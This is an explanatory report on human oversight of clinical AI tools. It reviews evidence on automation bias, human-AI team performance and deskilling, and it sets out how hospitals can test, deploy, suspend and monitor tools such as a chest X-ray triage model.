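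Sarah Jabbour and colleagues did have such a baseline. They gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, and the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without AI. An ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also built systematically biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. When the clinicians also saw the biased model's heat maps, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second opinions, cites this as evidence that visual explanations do not stop biased models from lowering accuracy.

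Explanations helped far more with the wolf classifier, but the students in that experiment were judging the model, while a doctor with a breathless patient is trying to make a diagnosis.

### Language models

A language model writes wrong advice as fluently as right advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but the review found no study that tested the idea directly.

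Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 to test whether doctors trained in AI literacy would still be misled by errors in an AI's advice. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training. Each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received advice without errors, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors reduced accuracy only on the three flawed cases, accuracy on those cases was about 28 points lower.

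Twenty hours of training, more than most hospitals could give everyone, did not fully protect these doctors from being misled by the software's errors. Because every participant took the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while incorrect support pushed accuracy below the baseline. A probability above 10% can't rise tenfold, so the figure probably refers to odds, in which case correct support would raise a 50% chance of being right to about 91%. The paper also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. The latter finding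 is discouraging for discharge summaries, which are slow to check.

The evidence on average performance is more mixed. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* suggests that such help can fail because doctors often dismiss correct suggestions in favour of their first impression. *AI Consilium* reports that in a later trial on managing patients, by the group that ran the 2024 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors diagnosed better with AI, whether it gave its opinion before or after they did.

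In January 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled the published evidence up to June 2025. Only ten peer-reviewed studies qualified, and only two or three could contribute to each pooled estimate:

- **Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation (two studies):** Clinicians with a language model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as clinicians without one. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with almost anything from disaster to a miracle.
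- **Combined scores for diagnosis and management (two studies):** The gain was 4.88 percentage points, with an interval from 0.65 to 9.12.
- **Time (three studies):** Clinicians with the model took 0.4 minutes longer, which was not a significant difference.

Only the second of the three results was statistically significant. But its prediction interval, the range in which the result of a similar study in a new setting would probably fall, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, so a hospital can't infer that its own doctors would improve. Wang and colleagues also found that the quality of documentation improved while factual error rates stayed at about 26% to 36%. A well-organised note with a factual error may be more dangerous than a messy one, since the next reader has less reason to doubt it.

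These averages go out of date quickly. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models are far stronger, so repeating the early trials might well show larger gains. Experiments in which researchers insert the errors should stay relevant longer, because they measure how people respond to a mistake rather than how often the model makes one. The pattern has continued in newer work, such as *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026).

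Most of these studies used written cases, but *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real care, where some specialists had help from a chatbot called PreA. If the specialists had simply adopted the chatbot's content, their notes should have looked different from those of colleagues without it. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two sets of notes apart. The researchers also found no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

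This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence that they would catch its errors. The notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot or if it had made few errors.

### Trials in which patients did better

The best evidence for using AI alongside clinicians comes from large trials in ordinary care. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, randomised more than 100,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

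Radiologists working with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, with 44% fewer readings and no significant rise in false alarms. Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that the AI approach was not meaningfully worse. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026) quotes a description of the outcomes of AI-supported mammography screening as "consistently favourable".

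Interval cancers are a useful measure because they include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. MASAI therefore shows that the whole arrangement worked at least as well as the old one. It does not show how often radiologists found cancers in mammograms that the software had given a low score. Even if radiologists were poor at this, the trial could still have succeeded as long as the software rarely gave a cancer a low score.

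CONCERN, an early-warning tool for hospital patients, also did well in a trial with more than 60,000 patients. It looks for signs of worry in how nurses keep records, such as extra checks on a patient at night. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the tool shortened the average stay by more than half a day and lowered the risk of sepsis by 7.5%. Patients were also about 25% more likely to be moved to intensive care. Given the shorter stays, the extra transfers more likely mean that staff acted sooner than that they were needlessly alarmed.

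The two trials measured patient outcomes, which matter more than scores on written cases, so a hospital deciding whether to adopt one of these tools should give the trials more weight than the experiments with planted errors. The experiments should carry more weight for a manufacturer deciding how much to rely on human review.

### Review weakens as trust grows

The experiments described so far measure reviewers over a short period, often a single session. MHRA calls human oversight a "lifecycle variable" because its quality can change while the product is in use. MHRA also warns that trust weakens review, but it bases this warning on workshop discussions in the AI Airlock, and nobody in the programme measured such a decline.

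The discussions covered two ways clinicians might end up reviewing less. The makers of DeepX AI, which helps triage skin lesions, asked whether they could plan to have clinicians confirm its output less often, in stages. The concern with Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool for discharge summaries, was that doctors would gradually read less closely without anyone deciding that they should. A planned reduction at least lets someone test whether it is safe.

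If a note-writing product made 11 errors per 1,000 outputs and reviewers caught 80% of them, 2.2 errors per 1,000 would reach patients' records. If the reviewers were busier and more trusting two years later and caught only 40%, 6.6 errors would get through, three times as many, even though the software had not changed. The manufacturer would have to cut the software's errors from 11 to about 3.7 per 1,000 to return to 2.2 with reviewers still catching 40%.

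That improvement might weaken review further, because people are more likely to miss things that appear rarely. A doctor who checks 30 outputs a day will encounter an error about every three days when the error rate is 11 per 1,000, but only about every nine days when it is 3.7 per 1,000. In a 2005 experiment outside medicine, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for particular objects. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

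MHRA concludes that manufacturers should reassess human review when its effectiveness changes, as they would any other risk control. Such changes are hard to notice, and workshop participants suggested review time and the extent of edits as indirect signs. MHRA also expects the trend in effectiveness to differ between clinical fields, so a figure from radiology may be a poor guide to how doctors check letters.

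### When the reviewer makes things worse

A reviewer can also introduce errors by changing correct outputs. In the example above, 989 of every 1,000 outputs are correct. If the reviewer catches 80% of the errors but wrongly alters 1% of the correct outputs, she removes 8.8 errors and adds 9.9. The records then contain about 12 errors per 1,000, compared with 11 if nobody had checked. This happens more easily as the software improves.

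In a *JAMA* essay in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that, in medicine generally, once AI alone is consistently better than clinicians alone, putting a human in or on the loop is likely to worsen the AI's performance. One of their reasons, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. Roughly 75% of studies on the topic find this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

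The essay relies partly on a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, many of them outside medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* gives the review's main results. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, a moderate effect. But they did slightly worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower the result when the AI was better.

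*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies, similarly found that clinicians and AI working together rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. Teams did better when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgement first. This complicates the case for hiding the X-ray tool's mark until the radiologist has recorded her finding. Having clinicians judge first may help them catch more of the software's errors but still worsen the team's average performance.

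There are good reasons not to remove the reviewer yet. The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulated examinations and that language models still behave unpredictably under adversarial testing. Two of its authors also have commercial interests in the field, since Neal Khosla runs the health AI company Curai Health and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) adds that many participants in the studies had never used an advanced generative system. With practice, they might learn when to trust such a system, but they might also stop checking its output.

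The averages also depend on the material the reviewers were given. A dermatologist who changes a few correct outputs to wrong ones in a test might still be the only person who notices that a photograph belongs to a different patient. Most experiments use clean data from the right patient, so they can't measure how often clinicians catch this kind of error.

### Performance after the AI is switched off

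A clinician needs enough skill to reach her own conclusion if she is to overrule the software, and she may lose some of that skill if she rarely works without it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas (bowel growths that can become cancer). AI can mark possible adenomas on the live video.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using such software. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

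The drop is more surprising because the doctors were experienced. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it. The patients may have differed in ways the analysis did not capture, and workload, staffing or the choice of cases may also have changed. A loss of skill within months is harder to believe than a slower one, and the doctors might instead have become less attentive when the usual marks were missing. Reduced attention would still harm patients, though it might be quicker to reverse.

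*Medical Economics*, reporting on the *JAMA* essay, describes loss of skill among endoscopists as already documented. That claim is too strong to rest on one before-and-after study. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to regular sessions without AI and compare both groups' unaided performance a year later.

A hospital that switches off faulty software depends on doctors who can work without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* includes the ability to proceed safely when the system is unavailable among the requirements for meaningful oversight. It also cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered supervision by an endoscopist necessary.

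### The 2026 critiques and the replies to them

Two medical journals published criticisms of clinician oversight within a month of each other. In *Clinician in the loop*, published in *The BMJ*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that the policy of clinician oversight shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In their example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but the AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the tool was right.

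Participants in the experiments lose nothing by disagreeing with the AI, but the doctor in this example has a personal reason to agree with it even when she is confident that it is wrong. Real reviewers might therefore accept more false alarms than the participants did.

In their *Lancet* viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues call human-in-the-loop oversight more symbolic than substantive. They point to harms that a single reviewer can't see, AI that amplifies existing inequities, and working conditions that leave clinicians no room to question outputs seriously. They say that in many low-income and middle-income countries, where each clinician cares for a very large number of patients, oversight that assumes a clinician is always available may even increase risk. For a doctor who sees 100 patients a day, spending two minutes checking each patient's output would take more than three hours.

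Neither article reports an experiment, but the evidence on automation bias supports their claim that clinicians can't be a reliable last defence. It doesn't show that review is worthless, since even the weak reviewers in the invented example removed 40% of the errors. Several replies are meant to keep that benefit.

Price, the law professor who criticises reliance on individual clinicians, still sees a role for them in the short term. According to The Regulatory Review, he wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles, with training and continuing support. The trial in Pakistan suggests that training alone won't be enough, and better screens can also help.

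**Selective review.** Reviewers could focus on the outputs most likely to contain errors. Suppose a doctor has time to skim all 1,000 outputs and catch 40% of the 11 errors, which leaves 6.6. She could instead spend five times as long on each of the 200 outputs about which the software is least certain. If those contain 7 of the errors and she catches 6, only 5 remain. In MASAI, similarly, the highest-risk mammograms went to two radiologists and the rest to one. Any errors among the other 800 outputs would get no review, so the method depends on how well the software estimates its own uncertainty.

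MHRA advises comparing AI's errors with those of current practice in the same field, though critics sometimes compare AI and its reviewers with perfection. An unaided clinician whose notes are 99% accurate makes 10 errors per 1,000, so patients would have fewer errors with the software even if reviewers caught only 40% of its errors. This is a strong argument against banning the software, although some experts advising MHRA preferred a framework that also considered how severe the errors were.

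None of these replies addresses Toro-Tobon and colleagues' complaint about responsibility. Patients may be safer on average while the doctor still takes the blame for an error she had little chance of catching. In the longer term, Price would evaluate some AI as an independent tool that must be safe without constant clinician oversight. Manufacturers could then no longer rely on doctors to make up for a weak product.

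Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three other changes. AI would be one input among several in clinical deliberation, communities would own governance bodies with the authority to suspend harmful systems, and liability would move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the software. The first change would take time that clinicians already lack. Moving liability seems more promising, because a hospital that had to pay for missed errors would have a financial reason to find out how many errors its reviewers catch. The new liability rules would also have to protect doctors who override the software in good faith, or the endocrinologist would still have reason to order the biopsy.

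## What must a hospital do before and after switching the software on?

A hospital can learn a good deal about the X-ray tool's errors and the work it will create before the tool affects any patient. It should check that the intended use fits, test the tool on its own films, run it in shadow deployment, release it to a few staff and only then expand. Before the first small release, the hospital needs a way to stop the tool, because a fault could harm a patient from then on.

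### Does the tool solve the hospital's problem?

The hospital should compare the software's intended use with what its staff do. If it is meant for fixed X-ray machines and a quarter of the emergency department's films come from portable ones, the hospital must exclude those films or find another product. It should also check that staff can act on a faster result.

In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report a trial using 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested from five NHS trusts, the bodies that run English hospitals. AI assessed the X-rays throughout, but it moved those it judged abnormal up the reading list only on randomly chosen days. The median time to a radiology report was 34 hours on those days and 47 hours on the others. The median wait for a CT scan was 53 days either way. Patients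 with lung cancer were diagnosed after a median of 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial's lead investigator told UCLH (2026), the hospital trust that led the trial, that the main delays came after the report, in steps such as telling the patient and finding a CT appointment. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI to reorder X-rays in this setting. Reordering might still help with a collapsed lung in an emergency department, where a doctor can act within minutes of the report and the wait for an X-ray to be read may well be the main delay. A hospital can find its main delay by timing each step before it buys any software.

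Many hospitals may have less choice. *AI rollout targets faster lung cancer diagnosis* reports that chest X-ray AI is due to reach every NHS trust in England by 2029, including those where patients mostly wait for CT.

### Testing on the hospital's own films

*RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) recommends that each hospital test a model on images that represent its own patients, scanners and diseases, and repeat the software tests after connecting the tool to the hospital's systems. For example, a very large image might use up the server's memory, even though the software ran perfectly at the manufacturer's office.

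A test on recent films gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. A sample of 1,000 contains about 20 collapsed lungs, and if the tool flags 18 of them, its true sensitivity could be from 68% to 99%. If the hospital searches its archive for 200 films with a confirmed collapse and the tool flags 180, the range narrows to between 85% and 94%. The hospital should choose films taken before treatment, because otherwise a tool could score well by detecting chest drains instead of collapsed lungs.

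### Shadow deployment in Greater Manchester

In shadow deployment, the tool runs on live cases while staff work as usual without seeing its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven trusts in Greater Manchester used shadow deployment to set up a product before switching it on. The product looks for 124 findings on a chest X-ray, none of which is "cancer". Each hospital has to decide in advance which findings will move an X-ray up the reading list.

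The team used films from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer to measure how many cancers each choice of findings would flag. They then used a two-month shadow deployment on 13,802 films requested by family doctors to measure how many films the radiologists would have to read early. Two months was far too short to find out which of those patients had cancer, so the team assumed that 1% of the films showed cancer.

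| Findings that trigger priority | 18 | 32 | 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 1,282 cancers flagged | 90.8% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Share of family doctors' films flagged | 10.8% | 21.6% | 37.9% |
| Estimated share of flags that are cancer | 8.4% | 4.4% | 2.6% |

Expanding the list from 18 findings to 32 would flag about seven more cancers among the 13,802 films, with about 213 false flags for each one. Expanding it from 32 to 41 would flag about two more, with over 1,100 false flags each. A group of radiologists, radiographers and respiratory physicians chose the list of 32. Their judgement mattered because patients in the cancer group were on average 12 years older and more often had curved spines and thin bones, so choosing findings purely on the statistics might have prioritised people for being old.

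The 95.9% can't show how often the tool would flag a cancer that radiologists miss, because the team included a cancer only if the original radiology report had described an abnormality that needed follow-up. Bramley and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the 32 findings and measured the result on the same films. Two of the authors work for the companies that supplied the AI and the platform it ran on. Still, the method is a cheap and easily copied way to estimate workload before going live.

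### What it costs

The best information on costs comes from a national programme in which NHS England gave £21 million to help 66 trusts introduce chest AI, an average of about £318,000 each (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025, *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*). The trusts expected to start in December 2023, but by June 2025, 43 of them were using the tools.

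Much of the delay came from ordinary administration. The trusts had different IT systems, so staff often had to connect the software separately at each one. Many trusts also would not process safety paperwork that didn't use their own templates.

The later evaluation, summarised in Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), found that the tools were cost-effective compared with the period just before deployment. Overall costs were lower and patients' health was negligibly better. Implementation costs were modest for a radiology department, but the records had notable gaps. Trusts often gave the project to clinicians or IT staff on top of their usual work, so some of the cost may have been unrecorded hours.

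Disagreements between the software and the radiologist also create work. In the trial by Woznitza and colleagues, the software and the radiologist disagreed on 28,261 films (30.3%), and experts reviewed 26,505 of these. If each review took three minutes, an invented figure, the total would be 1,325 hours. The paper's abstract reports actionable findings in 6,750 films, but that seems to include 1,756 that nobody reviewed. The reviewers' listed recommendations for action total 4,994, or about 19% of the films they reviewed.

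Reviewing some of the disagreements between the AI and the radiologist is probably worthwhile. Among patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the AI judged 53 films abnormal that the radiologist had reported as normal. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had judged the film abnormal. Before switching the tool on, a hospital should decide who will review disagreements.

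### Choosing the threshold

The X-ray tool has only one threshold to set, but the choice is similar to the one in Manchester. Of 10,000 X-rays, 200 show a collapsed lung. The table compares the tool's current threshold with a hypothetical stricter one.

| | Current threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| True flags | 180 | 160 |
| False flags | 980 | 294 |
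| Missed collapses | 20 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 16% | About 35% |

The stricter threshold removes 686 false flags and loses 20 true ones. If each false flag takes a radiologist two extra minutes, the change saves about 23 hours, or 69 minutes for each collapse that the tool no longer flags.

Whether the stricter threshold is better depends on how well and how soon radiologists read the unflagged films. Suppose they confirm every true flag and find 85% of the collapses that the tool misses. The current threshold misses 20 collapses and so leaves 3 patients undiagnosed, while the stricter one misses 40 and leaves 6. But if the current threshold's extra false alarms tire radiologists so much that they find only 70% of the missed collapses, it also leaves 6 patients undiagnosed. If the tool also sorts the reading list, the stricter threshold sends 40 collapses to the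 back instead of 20, though patients with a true flag wait behind fewer false alarms.

The radiologists who will read the films should make this choice together with the emergency doctors who wait for the reports. A manager should join them, because the current threshold makes sense only if the hospital pays for the extra 23 hours. Otherwise the radiologists will take that time from their checks on the unflagged films.

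The manufacturer can't choose the threshold well alone because it doesn't know the hospital's staffing, but it should specify the range of thresholds it has tested. A hospital that goes outside that range may be modifying the device and could take on some of the manufacturer's legal duties. A radiologist also shouldn't change the threshold during her shift, because the next one wouldn't know what an unflagged film meant.

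### Release to a few staff first

Shadow deployment can't show how people will respond to the tool, because nobody sees its output. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that a system that passes its tests move to a pilot in which people approve its actions, its privileges are limited and staff have tested a fallback. The X-ray tool might start with four radiologists on weekdays, when the IT staff are in the building. The pilot should then include some nights before the hospital expands the tool's use.

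The hospital should write down its criteria for expansion before the pilot starts. For the X-ray tool they might be:

- the tool flags between 10% and 13% of films, close to the 11.6% expected;
- no film waits more than an hour because of where the tool put it in the list;
- in a separate test with planted errors, radiologists find at least 80% of the collapses that the tool leaves unflagged;
- staff on call at night can turn the tool off within ten minutes.

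Many hospitals would struggle to check such criteria. Nuffield Trust's evaluators found many trusts poorly equipped to monitor the effects of AI, and this apparently did not affect which sites received funding.

A limited release also requires control over who sees the output. Ramsay and colleagues describe a site that couldn't ensure that only trained staff used the AI, because its imaging system did not set access for individual users. The site decided to keep a log of who had been trained, but staff recognised that this would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often.

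### Who may change, override, stop and restore it

AMIA, the US professional association for health informatics, divides human involvement into design, clinical, governance and learning loops, so no single person can do all of it. The table shows one workable way to divide authority for the X-ray tool. The clinical safety officer is a registered clinician trained in the risks of health software.

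| Decision | Manufacturer | Hospital | Clinical safety officer | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | States the tested range | Chooses within it, through a group that includes radiologists | Reviews the risks first | Helps to choose and may ask for a change |
| Override an output | Provides a quick way to do it | Gives her the time | Looks for patterns | Decides alone |
| Suspend the tool | Warns hospitals of known faults | Has someone on duty at all hours who can do it | May suspend it everywhere | May stop it at once if she thinks patients are in danger |
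| Restore it | Explains the fault and shows that the fix works | Makes the decision | Confirms that the risk is under control | Learns what changed before she uses it again |

Stopping the tool should be much easier than restarting it. If a radiologist suspends it needlessly on a night with 50 films, about one patient with a collapsed lung goes unflagged, and she still reads that film in order of arrival. But if she has to wait for a committee before stopping a faulty tool, every patient that night is exposed to the fault. A restart can usually wait until someone knows what went wrong.

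### Authority that exists only on paper

A radiologist may have all the authority listed in the table and still be unable to use it because of how the hospital organises her work.

Staffing is the most obvious problem. If a clinician is alone at night with 50 films waiting, phoning to suspend the tool stops her reading for 10 minutes. Reading targets make this worse, since a department that counts films per hour will record the call as lost output.

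Paperwork can also discourage overrides. If a clinician had to spend three minutes explaining each flag she rejects, the 980 false flags in 10,000 films would take 49 hours. With the stricter threshold, it would take less than 15 hours. The hospital could instead let her reject flags with one click and ask her to explain only a small random sample of them.

Fear of blame is harder to remove. Ramsay and colleagues report that some senior clinicians worried about who would be accountable if the AI missed a condition, and the training did not address this. Van Voorst drew on discussions with 121 clinicians and 35 ethicists and engineers for *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*. She found that responsibility for decisions made with algorithms was unevenly distributed, and that oversight got worse where clinicians lacked digital skills.

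Liability can fall on several parties. According to *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, a doctor who uses AI as decision support may be responsible because she makes the final decision. The hospital may share liability if it deploys an untested tool, trains staff badly or fails to arrange enough oversight, and the developer may be liable if the system is flawed. Guidance on how to divide liability fairly is still needed, according to the same article.

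In England, an NHS trust is generally liable for its employees' negligence, and a state-run scheme pays the compensation. A doctor there therefore faces less financial risk than she might think, but she may still have to answer to her professional regulator. It would help if the hospital had a written policy of supporting anyone who overrides or stops the tool in good faith, especially if the hospital has followed that policy before.

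### Which duties are binding?

*Beyond Automation* explains that Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support, follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think that the system endangers people, they must suspend its use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, adds that overseers need the technical means to deactivate the system. A hospital that cannot switch it off at night would probably not meet this requirement.

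Article 26 is binding law, but like Article 14 it will not apply to medical devices before August 2028, if it ever does.

In England, the DCB0160 standard requires hospitals and other health and care organisations that deploy health IT to appoint a clinical safety officer, record the hazards and write a safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, based on evidence, that the system is safe enough to use in that organisation. The Manchester team used its shadow results as evidence for its safety case.

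A hospital has to take DCB0160 seriously and needs a good reason to depart from it, but it has no absolute duty to comply. This is because health bodies must only "have regard to" the current versions of DCB0160 and its companion for manufacturers, DCB0129, as NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains, although NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that the guidance on both standards is "legally required".

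This will probably change. Amendments that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future standards to impose a duty of compliance, including on IT suppliers. A consultation on revising the two standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. The standards currently neglect AI governance, and focus groups that NHS England held before the consultation wanted them to cover it and to strengthen monitoring after a system goes live.

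In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies, published joint guidance. It covers governance, privacy, data security, bias, monitoring, staff training and the reporting of safety events. They made the guidance voluntary rather than a condition of accreditation.

None of the three yet requires a hospital to give its radiologists protected time for checking AI. Ordinary negligence law already applies, though, and a hospital that had ignored all this advice would find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

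### Going back to work without AI

Suspending the tool is easy in the first month, when everyone remembers how to work without it. It becomes harder if the hospital cuts staff because of the tool. In the MASAI breast screening trial, radiologists with AI needed 44% fewer readings. If a screening service had cut its staff to match, the remaining staff would face 79% more readings on the day the software stopped, because every 56 readings would become 100 again.

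Such a stop may come without warning. Nuffield Trust's evaluators report that one trust had to give up its tool when the supplier went bankrupt. A hospital may be unable to send its extra films to a neighbour if the neighbour relied on the same tool. In the ten groups of trusts that Ramsay and colleagues studied, every trust in a group had to use the same tool, and the groups chose only two of the 16 suppliers that had applied. If one of those two failed, whole regions would need extra readers in the same week.

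Clinicians' skills may decline too, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests. The hospital could have each radiologist read one list in ten without the tool, which would keep her in practice and show how well she works alone. Patients on those lists would lose whatever benefit the tool brings, so this is easier to justify for a tool that makes reading faster than for one that finds disease radiologists miss.

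The fallback plan should specify who will come in, which films can wait and how long the hospital can run without the tool. If it can manage only two days, it has become dependent on the tool, and its managers will be reluctant to suspend it even when a radiologist has good evidence of a fault. Keeping some spare capacity reduces the savings that may have justified buying the tool, but without that capacity the power to suspend it has little practical use.

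### Models that the hospital builds itself

A hospital that writes its own software has no outside manufacturer to warn it of faults, and no other hospital will report problems with the same model. But its developers know the local data, and a doctor with a complaint can speak in person to whoever built the model.

Shadow deployment is at least as useful here. A team at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, built a model to predict how long heart patients would stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how they ran it for six months on 1,052 admissions and stored its predictions where clinicians couldn't see them. Length of stay suits this method because the hospital learns the right answer when the child goes home. A hospital testing its own X-ray model would have to pay experts to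 establish which films showed a collapse.

EU device law exempts hospital-made devices from most of its requirements if the hospital meets certain conditions. The hospital must show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, work under a suitable quality system, and review experience from use. It may not transfer the device to another legal entity, so it can't give a successful model to a hospital run by another organization. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* (2026) proposes EURAID, a framework for hospitals that want to cooperate on such devices.

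Most of these devices may also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk duties because they do not need assessment by a notified body. A model for emergency patient triage probably would not, since the Act lists that use separately. The hospital would then have the duties of both provider and deployer.

The main danger is that one small team builds the model, tests it and decides whether it is good enough. The hospital should give the power to approve and suspend the model to someone outside that team. It should also have at least two people who can maintain the model. If the only person who understands it resigns, the hospital should suspend it until someone else understands it.

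## What can data from use reveal, and what does it miss?

Any hospital that runs AI software collects data with every case, whether it bought the software or built it. The X-ray tool's logs hold each film, its score and what the radiologist did next. They don't record which films really showed a collapsed lung, which is what the hospital most needs to know when judging the tool. To monitor the tool, the hospital has to find a substitute for that information or pay someone to supply it.

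### What each signal can show

| Signal | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Input changes | New machines, different patients or missing data, often within days | Whether the tool does worse as a result |
| Output rates | A sudden fault, such as twice as many flags | A modest rise in missed collapses |
| Confirmed outcomes | How often the tool was right | Anything about patients nobody followed up |
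| Subgroup results | Harm that the average hides | Precise rates for small groups |
| Complaints | Faults that users notice | Faults that nobody notices |
| Incident reports | Rare and serious failures | How common those failures are |
| Overrides | How often clinicians disagree with the tool | Who was right |
| Edits | How much users change a draft | Whether they corrected what mattered |
| Review time | How long an output stayed on the screen | Whether anyone was reading it |

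Hospitals get input and output data first because they don't have to wait for a diagnosis. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of change. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relationship to the diagnosis does not, as when older patients start to arrive. In label shift, the share of patients with the disease changes, as when flu spreads in winter. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and diagnosis changes, for example because doctors have adopted a new definition of the disease. Input logs can reveal covariate shift, but a hospital can confirm concept drift only by comparing inputs with diagnoses.

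Output rates are easy to monitor but can be falsely reassuring. At 90% sensitivity, the X-ray tool flags 116 films in every 1,000. If its sensitivity fell to 80%, it would lose only two true flags and still flag 114. The number of missed collapses would double, but nobody could see this on a chart of weekly flags. If a faulty update instead cut the tool's specificity from 90% to 80%, it would flag 214 films in 1,000, and radiologists would probably complain the same day.

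### When clinicians change fewer outputs

A drop in overrides can mean that the software makes fewer errors or that reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose reviewers of a note-writing product used to correct 8.8 errors per 1,000 outputs and now correct 4.4. If they still catch 80% of errors, the software now makes 5.5 per 1,000 outputs instead of 11, and 1.1 go uncorrected. If the software still makes 11, reviewers now catch only 40%, and 6.6 go uncorrected.

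A second clinician could find out which explanation is right by checking 1,000 randomly chosen outputs that reviewers had already accepted. Assuming she catches every remaining error, she has an 89% chance of finding four or more errors if review has weakened, but less than a 3% chance if the software has improved. At three minutes per output, the check would take 50 hours.

Edits are just as ambiguous. In a project linked to its discharge-summary tool, Safe Summarisation, NHS England tracked edit depth, the number of changes a user makes to a draft before accepting it. Its case study, which MHRA published, says users may edit less because they are tired and relying too heavily on the tool or because the summaries suit them better, and may edit more because the software has got worse. The project did detect more editing after an unsuccessful change to the model. NHS England says the explanations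 for a fall in edits need further study, and it never ran its planned test for over-reliance because it lacked time and regular users.

According to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, review times are also hard to interpret because many factors influence how clinicians behave. A doctor might read faster because she has learned the layout. If managers set minimum review times, staff could meet them by leaving the window open during a call. Edit logs also contain information that identifies staff, so the hospital has to decide who may see them before collecting them.

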